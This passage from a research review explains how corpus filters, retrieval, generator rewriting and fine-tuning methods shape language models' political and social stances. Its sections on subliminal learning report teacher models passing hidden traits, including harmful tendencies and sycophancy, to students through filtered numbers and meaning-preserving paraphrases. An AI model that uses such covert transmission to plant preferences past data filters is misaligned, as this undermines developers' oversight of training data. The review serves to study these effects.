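where *p*<sub>ref</sub>(*x*) and *p*<sub>crawl</sub>(*x*) are the probabilities of such a document in the reference set and in the crawl. The ranking therefore depends on the ratio between the two. Suppose biographies make up 10 per cent of the reference set and 5 per cent of the crawl, while chemistry articles make up 4 per cent and 0.5 per cent. Biographies score 0.67 and chemistry articles 0.89, so the filter keeps chemistry first, even though the reference set contains more biographies.

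In the team's experiments, stricter filtering generally improved models' scores on school science questions. With some reference sets, however, models trained on strictly filtered data were worse at predicting the reference texts than models trained on the unfiltered crawl. A developer might try to steer a corpus by choosing a reference set with agreeable values, but the filter may select text for whatever most distinguishes that set from the web, which could be its subject matter or its punctuation.

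Educational filters use a written prompt instead of a reference set. For FineWeb-Edu, a subset of the FineWeb crawl, a large language model rated sample pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, and a small classifier learned to predict those ratings. Which pages are kept therefore depends on how the prompt defines educational value.

### Whose text gets through

Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt the GPT-3 filter from its published description and ran it on 910,000 articles from American high school newspapers. The filter gave higher scores to articles from schools in richer, more educated and more urban areas. Each effect was small. For example, a doubling of local home values was associated with a rise of one percentage point in a school's average score. Together, the effects produced large differences between wealthy, educated cities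 and poor rural areas, though most of the variation between schools had other causes.

Subject and style mattered more. Among opinion pieces, articles about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than articles about food. Using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by 5 points, so the filter would penalize a first-hand account of a family loan, much as the rating prompt in instruction backtranslation does. The scores did not indicate accuracy, since articles from unreliable news sites scored as well as those from reliable ones.

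*AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) compared ten filters on 10.3 million websites whose owners had described themselves on an "about" page. Whose pages were kept depended on the reference set. When the reference set was pages linked from Reddit, the top-scoring 10 per cent of pages included 43 per cent of those by game developers. When it was Wikipedia, the favoured groups included sopranos, conductors and composers. Removing the bottom 10 per cent under the Wikipedia filter took out 19 per cent of pages by people who called themselves "mama". That could matter for a pipeline about family life, because it removes parents writing as parents at nearly twice the average rate.

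The largest regional effects came from language filters, which are supposed only to check that a page is in English. One filter was 2.4 times as likely to remove pages from Eastern Asia as pages from Northern Europe. Some of the rejected pages were in English but full of local names, and others gave the same text in two languages. Pages from Asia still did worst after Lucy and colleagues controlled for topic. Language filters may therefore remove the views of people who write in English from Seoul or Taipei.

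Newer studies have found large effects on dialect. *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 language, toxicity and quality filters on web pages and found that 13 were more likely to remove AAL than the English associated with white Americans. AAL made up about 0.03 per cent of documents in FineWeb but 0.0009 per cent in FineWeb-Edu. By the selection formula, the educational filter kept AAL documents at roughly one-thirtieth of the average rate.

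Those percentages come from an automatic classifier. When annotators who speak AAL checked a sample of the C4 documents it had flagged, they found features of AAL in fewer than half. Some of the flagged pages were lists of rappers' names. The annotators thought 51 per cent of the C4 texts that did show features of AAL were unlikely to come from a native speaker. These texts included marketing copy from companies imitating the dialect. Loosening the filter would therefore let in caricature as well as ordinary speech.

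A filter can also change how often a corpus mentions particular groups. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) applied seven filters to web pages from 2024 and counted the mentions of well-known people each one removed.

| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality, Wikipedia as reference | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
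| Quality, Reddit-linked pages as reference | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |
| List of banned words | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |

The quality filters removed more mentions of men, and the banned-word list removed more mentions of women, partly because it targets pornography. A pipeline that used both would partly offset one bias with the other, though the two would remove very different kinds of page. The quality filters also did little to make the text safer. The one based on Reddit-linked pages kept 55 per cent of all sentences but 69 per cent of those that word lists or toxicity classifiers had flagged as harmful, so the share of flagged sentences in the remaining text rose by about a quarter.

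Educational filters respond to style as well as content. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) had a model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia while preserving the information. The average score from the FineWeb-Edu classifier rose from 1.19 to 1.49. Across three such classifiers, 5 to 7 per cent of the pages rose from a score of 2 or lower to the usual threshold of 3. Scores rose in all 26 subject areas, but some, such as science, started much higher than others.

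The ratings that the classifiers imitate are part of the problem. Human raters using the FineWeb-Edu prompt scored 100 documents an average of 0.77 points lower than a large language model did. The researchers had picked documents whose scores changed most after rewriting, so the gap on ordinary pages may be smaller.

Because style affects which pages pass the filter, the order of filtering and rewriting matters. If a pipeline filters first, a plainly written forum post may never reach the generator, even though the same advice would have passed in an encyclopedic style. Rewriting first would give such posts a better chance, but the developer would have to pay to rewrite many pages that the filter then discards.

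Ceron and colleagues concluded that filtering and curation had "only a limited effect" on the overall political content of pre-training data, though they compared finished corpora and did not score the same pages before and after a filter. Their conclusion is consistent with the other studies, because a filter can remove most of a dialect or favour one profession over another without changing the ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning pages.

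### Retrieving a wider range of views

Some researchers have tried to make the retriever return a range of views. Most systems before *PRISM* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2025) relied on labels attached to a source, such as a newspaper's political rating. *PRISM* instead uses embeddings in which each number represents an article's slant on one topic.

Their method starts by grouping news articles with similar content. Each article carries its outlet's political rating, such as −1 for left, 0 for centre and 1 for right, and a group counts as controversial if it is large enough and its ratings vary widely. A language model then reads some articles from each controversial group and describes the typical left-leaning and right-leaning positions. On health funding, the left-leaning description mentions support for public health spending, and the right-leaning one mentions cost control and private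 insurance. Another model scores how well a new article matches each description, from 0 to 1. The article's slant on topic *i* is

$$e_i=s_i^{\text{right}}-s_i^{\text{left}}$$

An article that scores 0.8 on a topic's right-leaning description and 0.1 on its left-leaning one gets a slant score of 0.7, the difference between the two. Topics the article does not address get 0. A retriever could use an ordinary embedding to find documents on a topic, then use the slant scores to choose some from each side. Sun and colleagues report that PRISM outperformed general embedding models both at classifying political bias and at retrieving politically diverse articles.

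PRISM has some weaknesses as a method for building training data. Variation in ratings shows only that outlets on both sides covered a subject, so a hurricane could count as controversial even if they didn't disagree about it. The labels describe outlets rather than articles, so an unusual article in a partisan newspaper would get the wrong label. Many differences in values also don't fit a left-right scale. For example, people's views on lending money to a brother depend more on family custom and experience than on party, and PRISM would have no topic for this question unless the news covered it.

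Developers would also have to decide what mix of views they want. If they knew that retrieval and filtering together favoured one view by a factor of 1.8, as in the invented example, they could restore the original 60/40 split by keeping a random 56 per cent of the documents expressing that view. But the original split partly reflects who chose to post, so it isn't necessarily the right target. An equal split is no more neutral, because it gives a fringe opinion as much space as a common one.

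Another option is importance sampling, which resamples a crawl to match the make-up of a reference set. A developer could build the reference set to contain the desired range of views. Nait Saada and colleagues found that models trained this way predicted the reference set better than models trained on classifier-filtered data, but lacked some of the benchmark gains from classifier filtering. Developers who choose their data by benchmark score therefore have a reason to use classifier filtering, even though it gives them less control over the mix.

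## What the rewriting model adds to the retrieved text

The retriever and the filters determine which documents reach the generator, but the generator also has leanings from its earlier training. The values in a finished example therefore come from at least two sources, the author of the retrieved text and the generator. The more of the example the generator writes, the more its leanings can affect those values.

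### One paragraph used in three ways

Suppose a pipeline retrieves this invented paragraph from a blog:

> My brother's shop was failing, so I gave him 4,000 dollars. Friends told me to get it in writing, but you don't send your family an invoice. He hasn't paid me back, and I'd do it again.

Instruction backtranslation would leave the blogger's words intact. The same words would be an example of generosity if the instruction were "Write about a time you helped your family", but an example of carelessness if it were "Write in the voice of someone who is careless with money".

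A generator that rewrites the paragraph has many more choices to make. It might produce this: "Many people support relatives in financial difficulty. An informal gift can strengthen a relationship, but unclear expectations may cause tension. Putting the terms in writing protects both sides." This version concludes with advice that the blogger rejected. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) describes two common kinds of rewriting, one into higher-quality prose and one into conversational questions and answers. In the second kind, the generator also chooses the questions.

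Even a faithful rewrite can need material that isn't in the document. In an example from Ziegler and colleagues, the CRAFT generator turned a passage naming three proteins that matter in disease into a multiple-choice question. The right answer came from the passage, but the generator had to supply three wrong ones. To write such a question about the blogger's dilemma, it would have to decide which responses to list as mistakes.

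When the paragraph serves as a demonstration, the generator writes the entire new answer. If asked whether to guarantee a cousin's rent, it might copy the blogger's bluntness but still reply, "Don't sign for anything you can't afford to pay." The answer would reflect the blogger's belief about family only if the generator inferred that belief from the example and its own training didn't override it.

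Ziegler and colleagues call a dataset partially synthetic if people wrote some part of each example, as in backtranslation. They call CRAFT's output fully synthetic, although every example starts from a document that a person wrote. Data labeled fully synthetic can therefore still contain the values of the people who wrote the source documents.

### How rewriting changes a stance

Much of the evidence on rewriting comes from studies of writing assistants, which do a similar job to a generator. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and randomly chose 55 who could use GPT-4o-mini. Among those who had it write much of their text, the share of neutral essays was 68.9 per cent higher than among people without a model. But participants chose how heavily to use it, so people with weak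 opinions may have been more willing to let it write for them.

A second experiment avoids this problem. It used 86 essays that students wrote about self-driving cars in 2021, each with an expert's comments. The students had revised their drafts, and the team asked three newer models to revise the same drafts using the same comments. The students' revisions moved the essays' embeddings a short way in various directions. The models' revisions moved them further and in a shared direction, even when the prompt asked only for grammar corrections.

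One student argued that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars because "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". Claude Haiku, asked to fix the grammar, changed the reason to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits". Abdulhai and colleagues report a general drift towards supporting the cars, but they base this on reading examples rather than counting stances, and the shift in embeddings could partly reflect style.

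The change in style is clearer. Even when told to make minimal edits, the models cut pronouns by 31 to 56 per cent. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) found that rewriting personal narratives similarly reduced first-person language and moved the narration from particular events towards abstract reflection. Such rewriting could remove or alter a sentence like "I'd do it again tomorrow", which carries most of the blogger's opinion.

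Rewriting can make a text's tone more negative as well as more positive. In *CLEAR*, Huber and Niklaus (2025) had several models improve argumentative texts, including versions of the same self-driving essays. The English texts became more negative in tone on average, while some very short German texts became much more positive. These changes don't necessarily mean that the texts' stance changed, since a writer can oppose a policy in a positive tone. The best model in the study merged sentences far more often than it added or deleted them, which suggests that most of the original points remained in some form.

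Rewriting can also strengthen a slant. xAI's language model writes the articles in Grokipedia, an encyclopedia the company launched in October 2025. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Koch and Posztos, 2026) compared its biographies of American politicians with Wikipedia's. A classifier estimated the probability that each sentence's author supported conservatives and the probability that the author supported liberals. A biography's lean was the difference between the two, averaged over its sentences.

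In February 2026, 89 per cent of 572 Republican biographies leaned further right on Grokipedia than on Wikipedia. The 590 Democratic ones hardly moved on average, because some moved left and others moved right. Among 1,022 politicians with voting records in Congress, more conservative politicians had biographies that leaned further right, and this relationship was about twice as steep on Grokipedia as on Wikipedia. The most liberal politicians' biographies had moved left. Koch and Posztos suggest that the model may write about each politician as their supporters would. Wikipedia simply reports that Ohio's governor, Mike DeWine, signed an abortion law, while Grokipedia first calls him "a longstanding pro-life advocate".

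The classifier can't reliably distinguish taking a side from describing one, so some of the difference may come from fuller accounts of politicians' positions. Grokipedia is also an imperfect test of rewriting. According to *Epistemic Substitution* (2025), its early versions included articles copied or adapted from Wikipedia, but later versions seem to depend less on Wikipedia's text.

Other comparisons of the two encyclopedias disagree about tone. *Wikipedia and Grokipedia* (2026) found that the model kept the structure of Wikipedia's narratives but used more moralised language and emphasised conflict more. Earlier work summarised in *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) found more praise and less conflict in articles on US politics. These studies give developers no general rule for predicting how a generator will change a document's stance, so each combination of model, prompt and type of text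 needs its own test.

### Preferences with no visible trace

A rewrite that keeps the meaning intact may still pass on the generator's preferences. In 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues reported an effect called subliminal learning. They used fine-tuning or a system prompt to give a "teacher" model a trait, such as a preference for owls. The teacher then produced unrelated material, such as number sequences, code or worked mathematics. The team filtered out any reference to the trait and fine-tuned a "student", built from the same base model, on the remaining material. They trained a control student on the output of a model without the trait.

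After training on numbers generated by a teacher model that favoured owls, student models named owls as their favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than the original model did. Harmful tendencies also passed through numbers, even after the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations.

In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) tested the same effect with paraphrases, which are much closer to what a retrieval pipeline produces. The teacher and the student were both GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model. The researchers told the teacher in its system prompt to love a particular animal, then had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences on other subjects, with instructions to preserve the meaning and act as "a lens, not a filter". Another model scored each paraphrase for accuracy, and only those above 0.95 out of 1 stayed in the data.

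After fine-tuning on 10,000 paraphrases, students of the dolphin-loving teacher chose dolphins 19.1 points more often than students of a neutral teacher. The effect was 11.1 points for eagles and only 2 to 3 points for elephants and wolves. The effect for owls was not statistically significant.

The team then gave the teachers sentences that insulted their favourite animals, such as one calling dolphins "vicious bullies". The effect was almost the same, at 18.1 points for dolphins and 12.8 for eagles. A neutral teacher's paraphrases of the same insults produced no significant change. The teachers softened or reversed the insult in at most about 0.3 per cent of the accepted paraphrases. Strict instructions and filtering can therefore preserve the source's stance without stopping the generator from passing on the opposite preference.

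### Why a shared base model matters

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, offer an explanation. A system prompt shifts the numbers inside a model, called activations, as it processes text. The average shift is

$$v_{\text{teacher}}=\mathbb{E}_x\left[h(s_{\text{trait}},x)-h(s_{\text{neutral}},x)\right]$$

where *h*(*s*, *x*) stands for the activations when the model reads the prompt *x* under the system prompt *s*, and the average covers many prompts. Fine-tuning on the teacher's output shifted the student's activations in nearly the same direction. When the team cancelled this shift in the teacher while it was generating the data, almost all of the effect disappeared.

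The shift that makes the teacher favour owls also changes its choice of numbers in ways peculiar to that model. A student with the same base model can best imitate those numbers by making the same shift, so it comes to favour owls too. Another model represents owls differently, so the same numbers don't lead it to the same preference. ISARA and Self-Instruct meet the condition of a shared base model because both train a model on its own output, but a pipeline with an unrelated generator may not.

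The effect is also easy to disrupt. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that it depends on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains small additions to a model instead of all its weights. In their tests on open models, the effect was strongest with additions of intermediate size and disappeared under full fine-tuning. It also depended on the system prompt. One student of a teacher model with a preference for wolves mentioned them in 50.4 per cent of answers when the system prompt matched the one from training, but in only 12.9 per cent with no system prompt. The original model's rate was 8.9 per cent.

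*Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) reproduced the original finding, but the strength of the effect varied widely. Preferences for politicians passed on more strongly than preferences for animals. One Qwen student named Donald Trump in about 78 per cent of its answers, compared with 0.06 per cent for the control. Ministral 8B showed almost no effect. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that students also tend to pick up preferences similar to the teacher's, so testing only for the original trait could miss part of the change.

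A student model that doesn't pick up its teacher's trait may still have trained on data that contains it. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, recovered descriptions of the teacher's trait from datasets that had not affected their students. When they changed how they trained the students, some picked up the trait. A developer who changes the fine-tuning method could therefore bring out a preference that earlier tests had missed.

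A model can even pass on a trait without writing anything. Hu and colleagues used a model to score existing preference data by how well it agreed with a prompt describing a trait, then kept the best matches. Training on the selected pairs made models more sycophantic or harmful, including models other than the scorer. A pipeline that uses a model only to rate human-written examples might have the same problem.

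### Transfer between model families

In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested whether opinions pass between different models through ordinary task data. As teachers, they trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B on different mixtures of survey answers, in pairs with opposed leanings on questions that divide Americans by party, education or religion. In the party pairs, for example, one teacher mostly gave the majority answers of Democrats and the other those of Republicans.

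Each teacher answered 5,000 questions from each of three standard tests: WinoGrande (commonsense puzzles), MMLU (exam questions on many subjects) and GSM8K (school mathematics). None of the questions asked for opinions. The students, Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3 1.7B and OLMo 2 1B, then trained on one set of answers at a time. Qwen3 and OLMo 2 belong to different model families from the teachers.

To measure a model's leaning, the team counted how many of its survey answers matched the majority view of each group:

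$$\text{Agr}=\frac{n_1}{n_1+n_2}$$

Here *n*<sub>1</sub> and *n*<sub>2</sub> are the numbers of matches with the first and second groups, so 0.5 means no leaning. The preference gap is the difference between two students whose teachers had opposed leanings:

$$\Delta_{\text{pref}}=\text{Agr}(S^+)-\text{Agr}(S^-)$$

*S*<sup>+</sup> learned from the teacher closer to the first group, and *S*<sup>−</sup> from the one closer to the second. If *S*<sup>+</sup> scores 0.52 and *S*<sup>−</sup> scores 0.48, the gap is 0.04, or 4 points. The table gives the average gaps for survey questions that the teachers' opinion training covered and, separately, for other questions.

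| Model | Gap on covered questions | Gap on other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (teachers) | 62.8 | 29.2 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 5.6 | 3.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 1.5 | 1.0 |

The students picked up only a small part of their teachers' leanings. On covered questions, the OLMo students' gap was about 9 per cent of the teachers', and the Qwen students' was about 2 per cent. The students' gaps were largest for religion, although the teachers differed more on education. The gaps were also larger when the teachers' training ended with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, and smallest when DPO followed SFT directly.

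A single gap of this size would be weak evidence, because agreement scores typically varied by 1 to 8 points when Liu and colleagues repeated the teachers' opinion training with new random seeds. But each student average covers 45 pairs, and the average gap was positive for every task, topic, student and method of training the teachers.

Some of the transfer may have little to do with values. The survey questions had numbered options, as WinoGrande does, and opposed teachers differed by up to 65 points in how often they chose option 1 on WinoGrande. A student could have learned a habit of picking certain numbers. In a separate test, reversing the order of the survey options usually reversed the relationship between a model's leaning and its training data, so the opinion training itself had partly taught such a habit. MMLU is better evidence that opinions transferred, because its options have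 letters, the teachers chose each letter about equally often, and the students still picked up the leanings.

The transfer to OLMo and Qwen seems to conflict with the need for a shared base model. The breadth of the questions may explain this, since earlier work cited by Hu and colleagues found that traits can pass between unrelated models when the prompts cover a wide range of subjects. Unlike number sequences, some of the teachers' answers may also have reflected their leanings in ways that any model could learn. Liu and colleagues trained the students with LoRA, so whether the effect survives full fine-tuning is unknown.

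### When the corpus and the training data disagree

The finished data may therefore contain a value that is absent from the retrieved corpus. In the invented rewrite, the generator added the advice to put the terms in writing, although the only retrieved author had rejected it. Replacing the blog with another source might not remove the advice, because the generator could add it to whatever it receives. Conversely, a corpus could contain thousands of accounts like the blogger's and still yield no example of someone giving money without conditions.

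Developers can separate the effects of the retrieved text and the rewriting model by changing one at a time, as Gisler and colleagues did when they had a neutral model paraphrase the same sentences. If developers passed the same documents through two generators and compared the stances of the results, they would see a change like the added advice about written terms. They would not have seen the preference for dolphins, which became visible only after a student model had trained on the paraphrases.

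## How fine-tuning turns the mix of views into a model's values

A model doesn't necessarily reproduce the mix of views in its training data. If 60 per cent of the answers about family loans advise against lending, the trained model might advise against it 60 per cent of the time, almost always, or no more often than it did before fine-tuning. Several teams have tested how the mix affects a model's views by changing the fine-tuning data and measuring the stances of the resulting models.

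### How SFT data changes stances

Bhatia and colleagues treat a model's average stance on a topic as its value. They tracked stances on 11 topics, including abortion, immigration and the death penalty, during training. GPT-4o labelled the stances, and two of the researchers agreed with 92 per cent of the 100 labels they checked.

The team used two measures of change. Drift magnitude is the change in a stance's average probability between two points in training, *t* and *t′*:

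$$M_s(t,t')=v_{t'}(s)-v_t(s)$$

Here *v<sub>t</sub>*(*s*) is the average probability of stance *s* at point *t*. Drift time is the fraction of training steps before a stance's probability comes within the 95 per cent confidence interval of its highest or lowest level. If support for immigration rises from 0.2 to a peak of 0.5 and enters the peak's confidence interval after 100 of 1,000 steps, the drift magnitude is 0.3 and the drift time is 0.1.

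The team fine-tuned four base models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families, on each of two popular datasets. From WildChat, the team used about 256,000 real conversations between people and GPT-3.5. From Alpaca, it used about 47,000 examples that an OpenAI model had generated from Self-Instruct's 175 seed tasks. Both datasets were made to improve general instruction-following, not to teach values.

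To estimate the stances in each dataset, the team retrieved the examples most similar to their test questions and had GPT-4o label those too. In WildChat, 72.3 per cent of the retrieved examples were neutral, while in Alpaca, 67 per cent were supportive. Training shifted the models' answers in the same directions. On immigration, training Llama 3 3B on WildChat raised the neutral share of its answers by 0.38. Training the same model on Alpaca raised the supportive share by 0.15 and the neutral share by only 0.01.

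The change on WildChat came early, with a drift time of 0.09. By a rough calculation, that is 540 of 6,000 training steps, or 70,000 examples. The team measured stances only every 500 steps, so most of the change may have come sooner.

In a sample of 500 WildChat examples labelled neutral, 62 per cent were refusals and 38 per cent were balanced discussions. A model trained on WildChat may therefore have learned to decline such questions rather than weigh both sides. Answers in favour of the death penalty and answers in favour of LGBTQ rights both count as "support", so Alpaca's 67 per cent support probably reflects an agreeable manner more than a political position. Bhatia and colleagues connect this figure to earlier findings that synthetic instruction data tends to be overly agreeable.

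The experiment shows that the choice of SFT data can change a model's stances, but it doesn't show which feature of the data is responsible, because WildChat and Alpaca differ in size, questions and the model that wrote the answers. Replacing Alpaca's 175 seeds while keeping its generator might have had a much smaller effect.

### Why preference optimisation often changes little

The team then trained the SFT models on two standard preference datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF. They compared DPO, PPO (a reinforcement learning method that uses a separate reward model) and SimPO (a simpler relative of DPO). They describe the changes in stance as minimal. Most of the shifts they report for UltraFeedback are under 0.2, though support for action on climate change rose by 0.27 under SimPO, which isn't negligible compared with the 0.38 from SFT.

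Their explanation is that the chosen and rejected answers in these datasets usually take nearly the same stance and differ mainly in length, tone or style. The DPO loss for one pair shows why that matters:

$$L=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_0(y_w)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_0(y_l)}\right)$$

Here *y<sub>w</sub>* is the chosen answer and *y<sub>l</sub>* the rejected one. The model being trained gives an answer *y* the probability *π*(*y*), and the model before this stage gives it *π*<sub>0</sub>(*y*). The function *σ* maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and *β* is a setting, often 0.1. The loss falls when the chosen answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one.

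Suppose both answers advise against lending money to a brother, but the chosen one is more polite. If the model becomes more likely to give that advice in general, both terms rise by about the same amount, so the loss hardly changes, but if it becomes more polite, the loss falls. Training on this pair therefore mostly teaches politeness.

To test the explanation, the team built preference data with a wide gap in values between the chosen and rejected answers. They took 9,453 prompts on the 11 topics from the two standard datasets and had Qwen2.5 72B write two answers to each, one supporting the topic and one opposing it. In one version of the data, the supportive answer was always chosen, and in the other it was always rejected. The table gives the change in the probability of the chosen stance for Llama 3 3B, starting from the version trained on WildChat.

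| Topic | Chosen stance | PPO | SimPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | Support | 0.00 | +0.15 | +0.53 |
| Immigration | Oppose | +0.08 | +0.02 | +0.46 |
| Abortion | Support | −0.01 | +0.43 | +0.84 |
| Abortion | Oppose | +0.01 | 0.00 | +0.90 |
| Climate change action | Support | +0.05 | +0.24 | +0.44 |
| Climate change action | Oppose | +0.04 | +0.02 | +0.57 |
| Death penalty | Support | 0.00 | −0.01 | +0.30 |
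| Death penalty | Oppose | +0.14 | −0.01 | +0.81 |

When the chosen and rejected answers differed widely in stance, DPO could largely replace the stance that SFT had produced. On abortion, it moved the model almost completely to whichever side the chosen answers took. PPO changed the model's stance little, which the researchers attribute to a penalty for moving away from the SFT model. Weakening that penalty allowed larger changes. SimPO has no such penalty, but its training signal fades once the chosen answer scores higher than the rejected one by a set margin.

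According to Bhatia and colleagues, DPO strengthens a stance that the SFT model already favours but only partly instils one that it doesn't. This fits the Qwen3 4B results better than the Llama results above. In Qwen3 4B, DPO raised support for immigration by 0.56 but opposition by only 0.16, and it raised opposition to the death penalty by 0.50 but support by only 0.16. In Llama, support for racism fell by 0.07 after DPO on answers meant to support it, either because the generator had softened those answers or because earlier training outweighed them.

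Some of DPO's larger effect may come from its learning rate, which was 20 times higher than that of PPO or SimPO because the team followed the recommended settings for each method. The published results for models trained on Alpaca also show PPO raising opposition by as much as 0.54, which conflicts with the claim that PPO preserves the SFT stances. But the drift magnitudes for Llama and Qwen are identical to the last digit, so at least one set is probably a mistake.

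### Eleven mixtures of opinion

In their main experiment, Liu and colleagues varied the mix of opinions while keeping the questions fixed, which makes it easier to interpret than a comparison of WildChat with Alpaca. They also used the experiment to produce the teacher models for testing transfer between models. On each survey question, two groups' most common answers fell on opposite sides of the scale. The pairs of groups were Democrats and Republicans, college graduates and people with no more than a high school education, and evangelical Protestants and everyone else.

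The party comparison used 200 such questions. Half were set aside for testing, and each of the others was expanded into 25 rewordings, which gave 2,500 training examples. The dataset had 11 versions. The share of examples with the most common Democratic answer rose from 0 to 100 per cent across them, in steps of 10, and the rest had the most common Republican answer.

The team trained three base models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, then tested each on questions that the training data covered in other words and on questions it didn't cover. The amplification score compares the agreement score from their transfer tests, Agr, where 0.5 again means no leaning, with the first group's share of the training data, *p*:

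$$\text{Amp}(p)=\begin{cases}\text{Agr}(p)-p & \text{if } p>0.5\\ p-\text{Agr}(p) & \text{if } p<0.5\end{cases}$$

A positive amplification score means that the model's answers are more lopsided than its data. For example, after SFT on data with 60 per cent Democratic answers, Llama 3.1 8B had an agreement score of 0.72 on covered questions, so its amplification score was 0.72 − 0.60 = 0.12. With 40 per cent Democratic answers, its agreement score was 0.26, so its amplification score was 0.40 − 0.26 = 0.14. After training on some mixtures, the model expressed little of the minority view. When 80 per cent of the answers in the education data came from the graduates' side, for instance, its agreement score was 0.97.

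Part of this amplification comes from the scoring, which counts only the model's most likely answer. A model that gives the Democratic answer a probability of 0.6 on every question has reproduced a 60/40 mix perfectly, yet its agreement score would be 1. If the Democratic answers were spread at random over the 25 rewordings of each question, they would be in the majority for about 85 per cent of the questions. A model that learned the more common answer to each question would therefore score about 0.85. When Liu and colleagues recalculated the scores from the full probabilities, amplification was lower for every method, with the largest drop after SFT alone, but it didn't disappear.

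The team also compared sequences of training methods, all starting with SFT. In GRPO, the model gives eight answers to a prompt and is rewarded for those that match a target answer. Here, the trainer drew the target from the first group with probability *p*. Every stage before the last used an even mix of opinions, so the models mostly entered the final stage close to neutral. The table gives the amplification scores in percentage points, averaged over the three models and the three pairs of groups.

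| Training sequence | Covered questions | Uncovered questions |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 15.4 | −5.0 |
| SFT, DPO | 16.5 | −6.6 |
| SFT, GRPO | 8.9 | −7.7 |
| SFT, GRPO, DPO | 12.9 | −8.8 |
| SFT, DPO, GRPO | 4.4 | −10.3 |

On covered questions, 44 of the 45 combinations of sequence, model and pair of groups had a positive average. The amplification also persisted when the team mixed in five general exam questions for every opinion question. A small set of retrieved examples could therefore determine a model's answers on the questions it covers, even within a much larger training set.

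On questions the training data didn't cover, the models still moved towards the majority in the data, but less than on questions it did cover. Most of the movement came between mixtures of 30 and 70 per cent, and beyond that the scores levelled off. The uncovered questions came from the same surveys and divided the same groups, so questions on unrelated subjects might show an even smaller effect. In a pipeline about family loans, a lopsided corpus would probably have a strong effect on answers about lending to relatives and a weaker one on answers about caring for elderly parents.

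When the models wrote out their reasoning before answering, amplification mostly disappeared on covered questions. Their agreement scores stayed close to the proportions in the data, so a 60/40 mix produced answers split roughly 60/40. On uncovered questions, the mix had less influence than without reasoning. The models had learned to reason from explanations that GPT-5.4 wrote to justify answers it had been given. A model that learned to reason by solving problems may respond differently to a lopsided mix.

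### Why the methods differ

Much of the difference between SFT and DPO follows from their losses. Suppose a share *p* of the training examples favour answer A and the rest favour answer B. The SFT loss is lowest when the model gives A with probability *p*. For DPO, setting the derivative of the average loss to zero gives

$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)}=\frac{\pi_0(A)}{\pi_0(B)}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

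With *β* at 0.1, the value in both studies, a 60/40 mix multiplies the model's odds of giving answer A by 1.5 to the power of 10, or about 58. A model that began with even odds would end up giving A about 98 per cent of the time. Training may stop well before that point, but the direction fits the results. On covered questions with evenly mixed data, confidence was about 0.7 after SFT and DPO but below 0.25 after SFT alone. (On this scale, 0 means that all options are equally likely and 1 means certainty.)

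GRPO learns by comparing the eight answers. If the model picks the same option all eight times, the rewards are nearly equal and GRPO has little to learn from. That probably explains why amplification was weakest when GRPO followed DPO, which had already made the models confident. A low amplification score for GRPO after DPO is therefore not good evidence that GRPO accurately reproduces the mix in the data, since GRPO may have had little effect.

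### When balanced data undoes a preference

A developer who finds that a model has picked up a slant from its corpus may try to correct it with balanced data. To test whether this works, Liu and colleagues took 11 versions of Llama 3.1 8B whose agreement with Democrats ranged from 0.00 to 0.99 and trained each further on all 11 mixtures.

In a second round of SFT, every version's agreement score crossed 0.5 when Democratic answers made up somewhere between 40 and 60 per cent of the new data, whatever the model's starting preference. Balanced data in a DPO stage left the models close to where they started. The DPO formula predicts this, because when *p* is 0.5 the last factor equals 1 and the odds don't change. Under the formula, a model that favours the Republican answer by 10 to 1 needs about 56 per cent Democratic pairs to return to even odds, and one that favours it by 1,000 to 1 needs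 about 67 per cent. Liu and colleagues likewise found that removing stronger preferences took a larger majority of opposing answers.

With GRPO, some models never reached balance, even when every target answer came from the other side. If a model almost always picks the Republican answer, its eight attempts may not include a Democratic one to reward. Combining DPO and GRPO after SFT gave worse results for most models, and the effect of the order depends on the model. When GRPO came last, 4 of the 11 starting versions of Llama never reached balance, compared with 5 of 11 for Qwen3 8B and 8 of 11 for OLMo 2 7B. When DPO came last, the numbers were 3 for Llama, 7 for Qwen3 and 0 for OLMo 2.

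A preference that later training has reversed can come back if that training is partly undone. In one test, the team halved the change that the final training stage had made to a model's weights. Among models that had first learned to favour Republican answers and then Democratic ones, 59 per cent of the Democratic answers flipped to Republican ones, compared with only 1 per cent among models that favoured Democratic answers after both stages. Two models with the same agreement score can therefore differ in how easily their answers change, depending on their earlier training.

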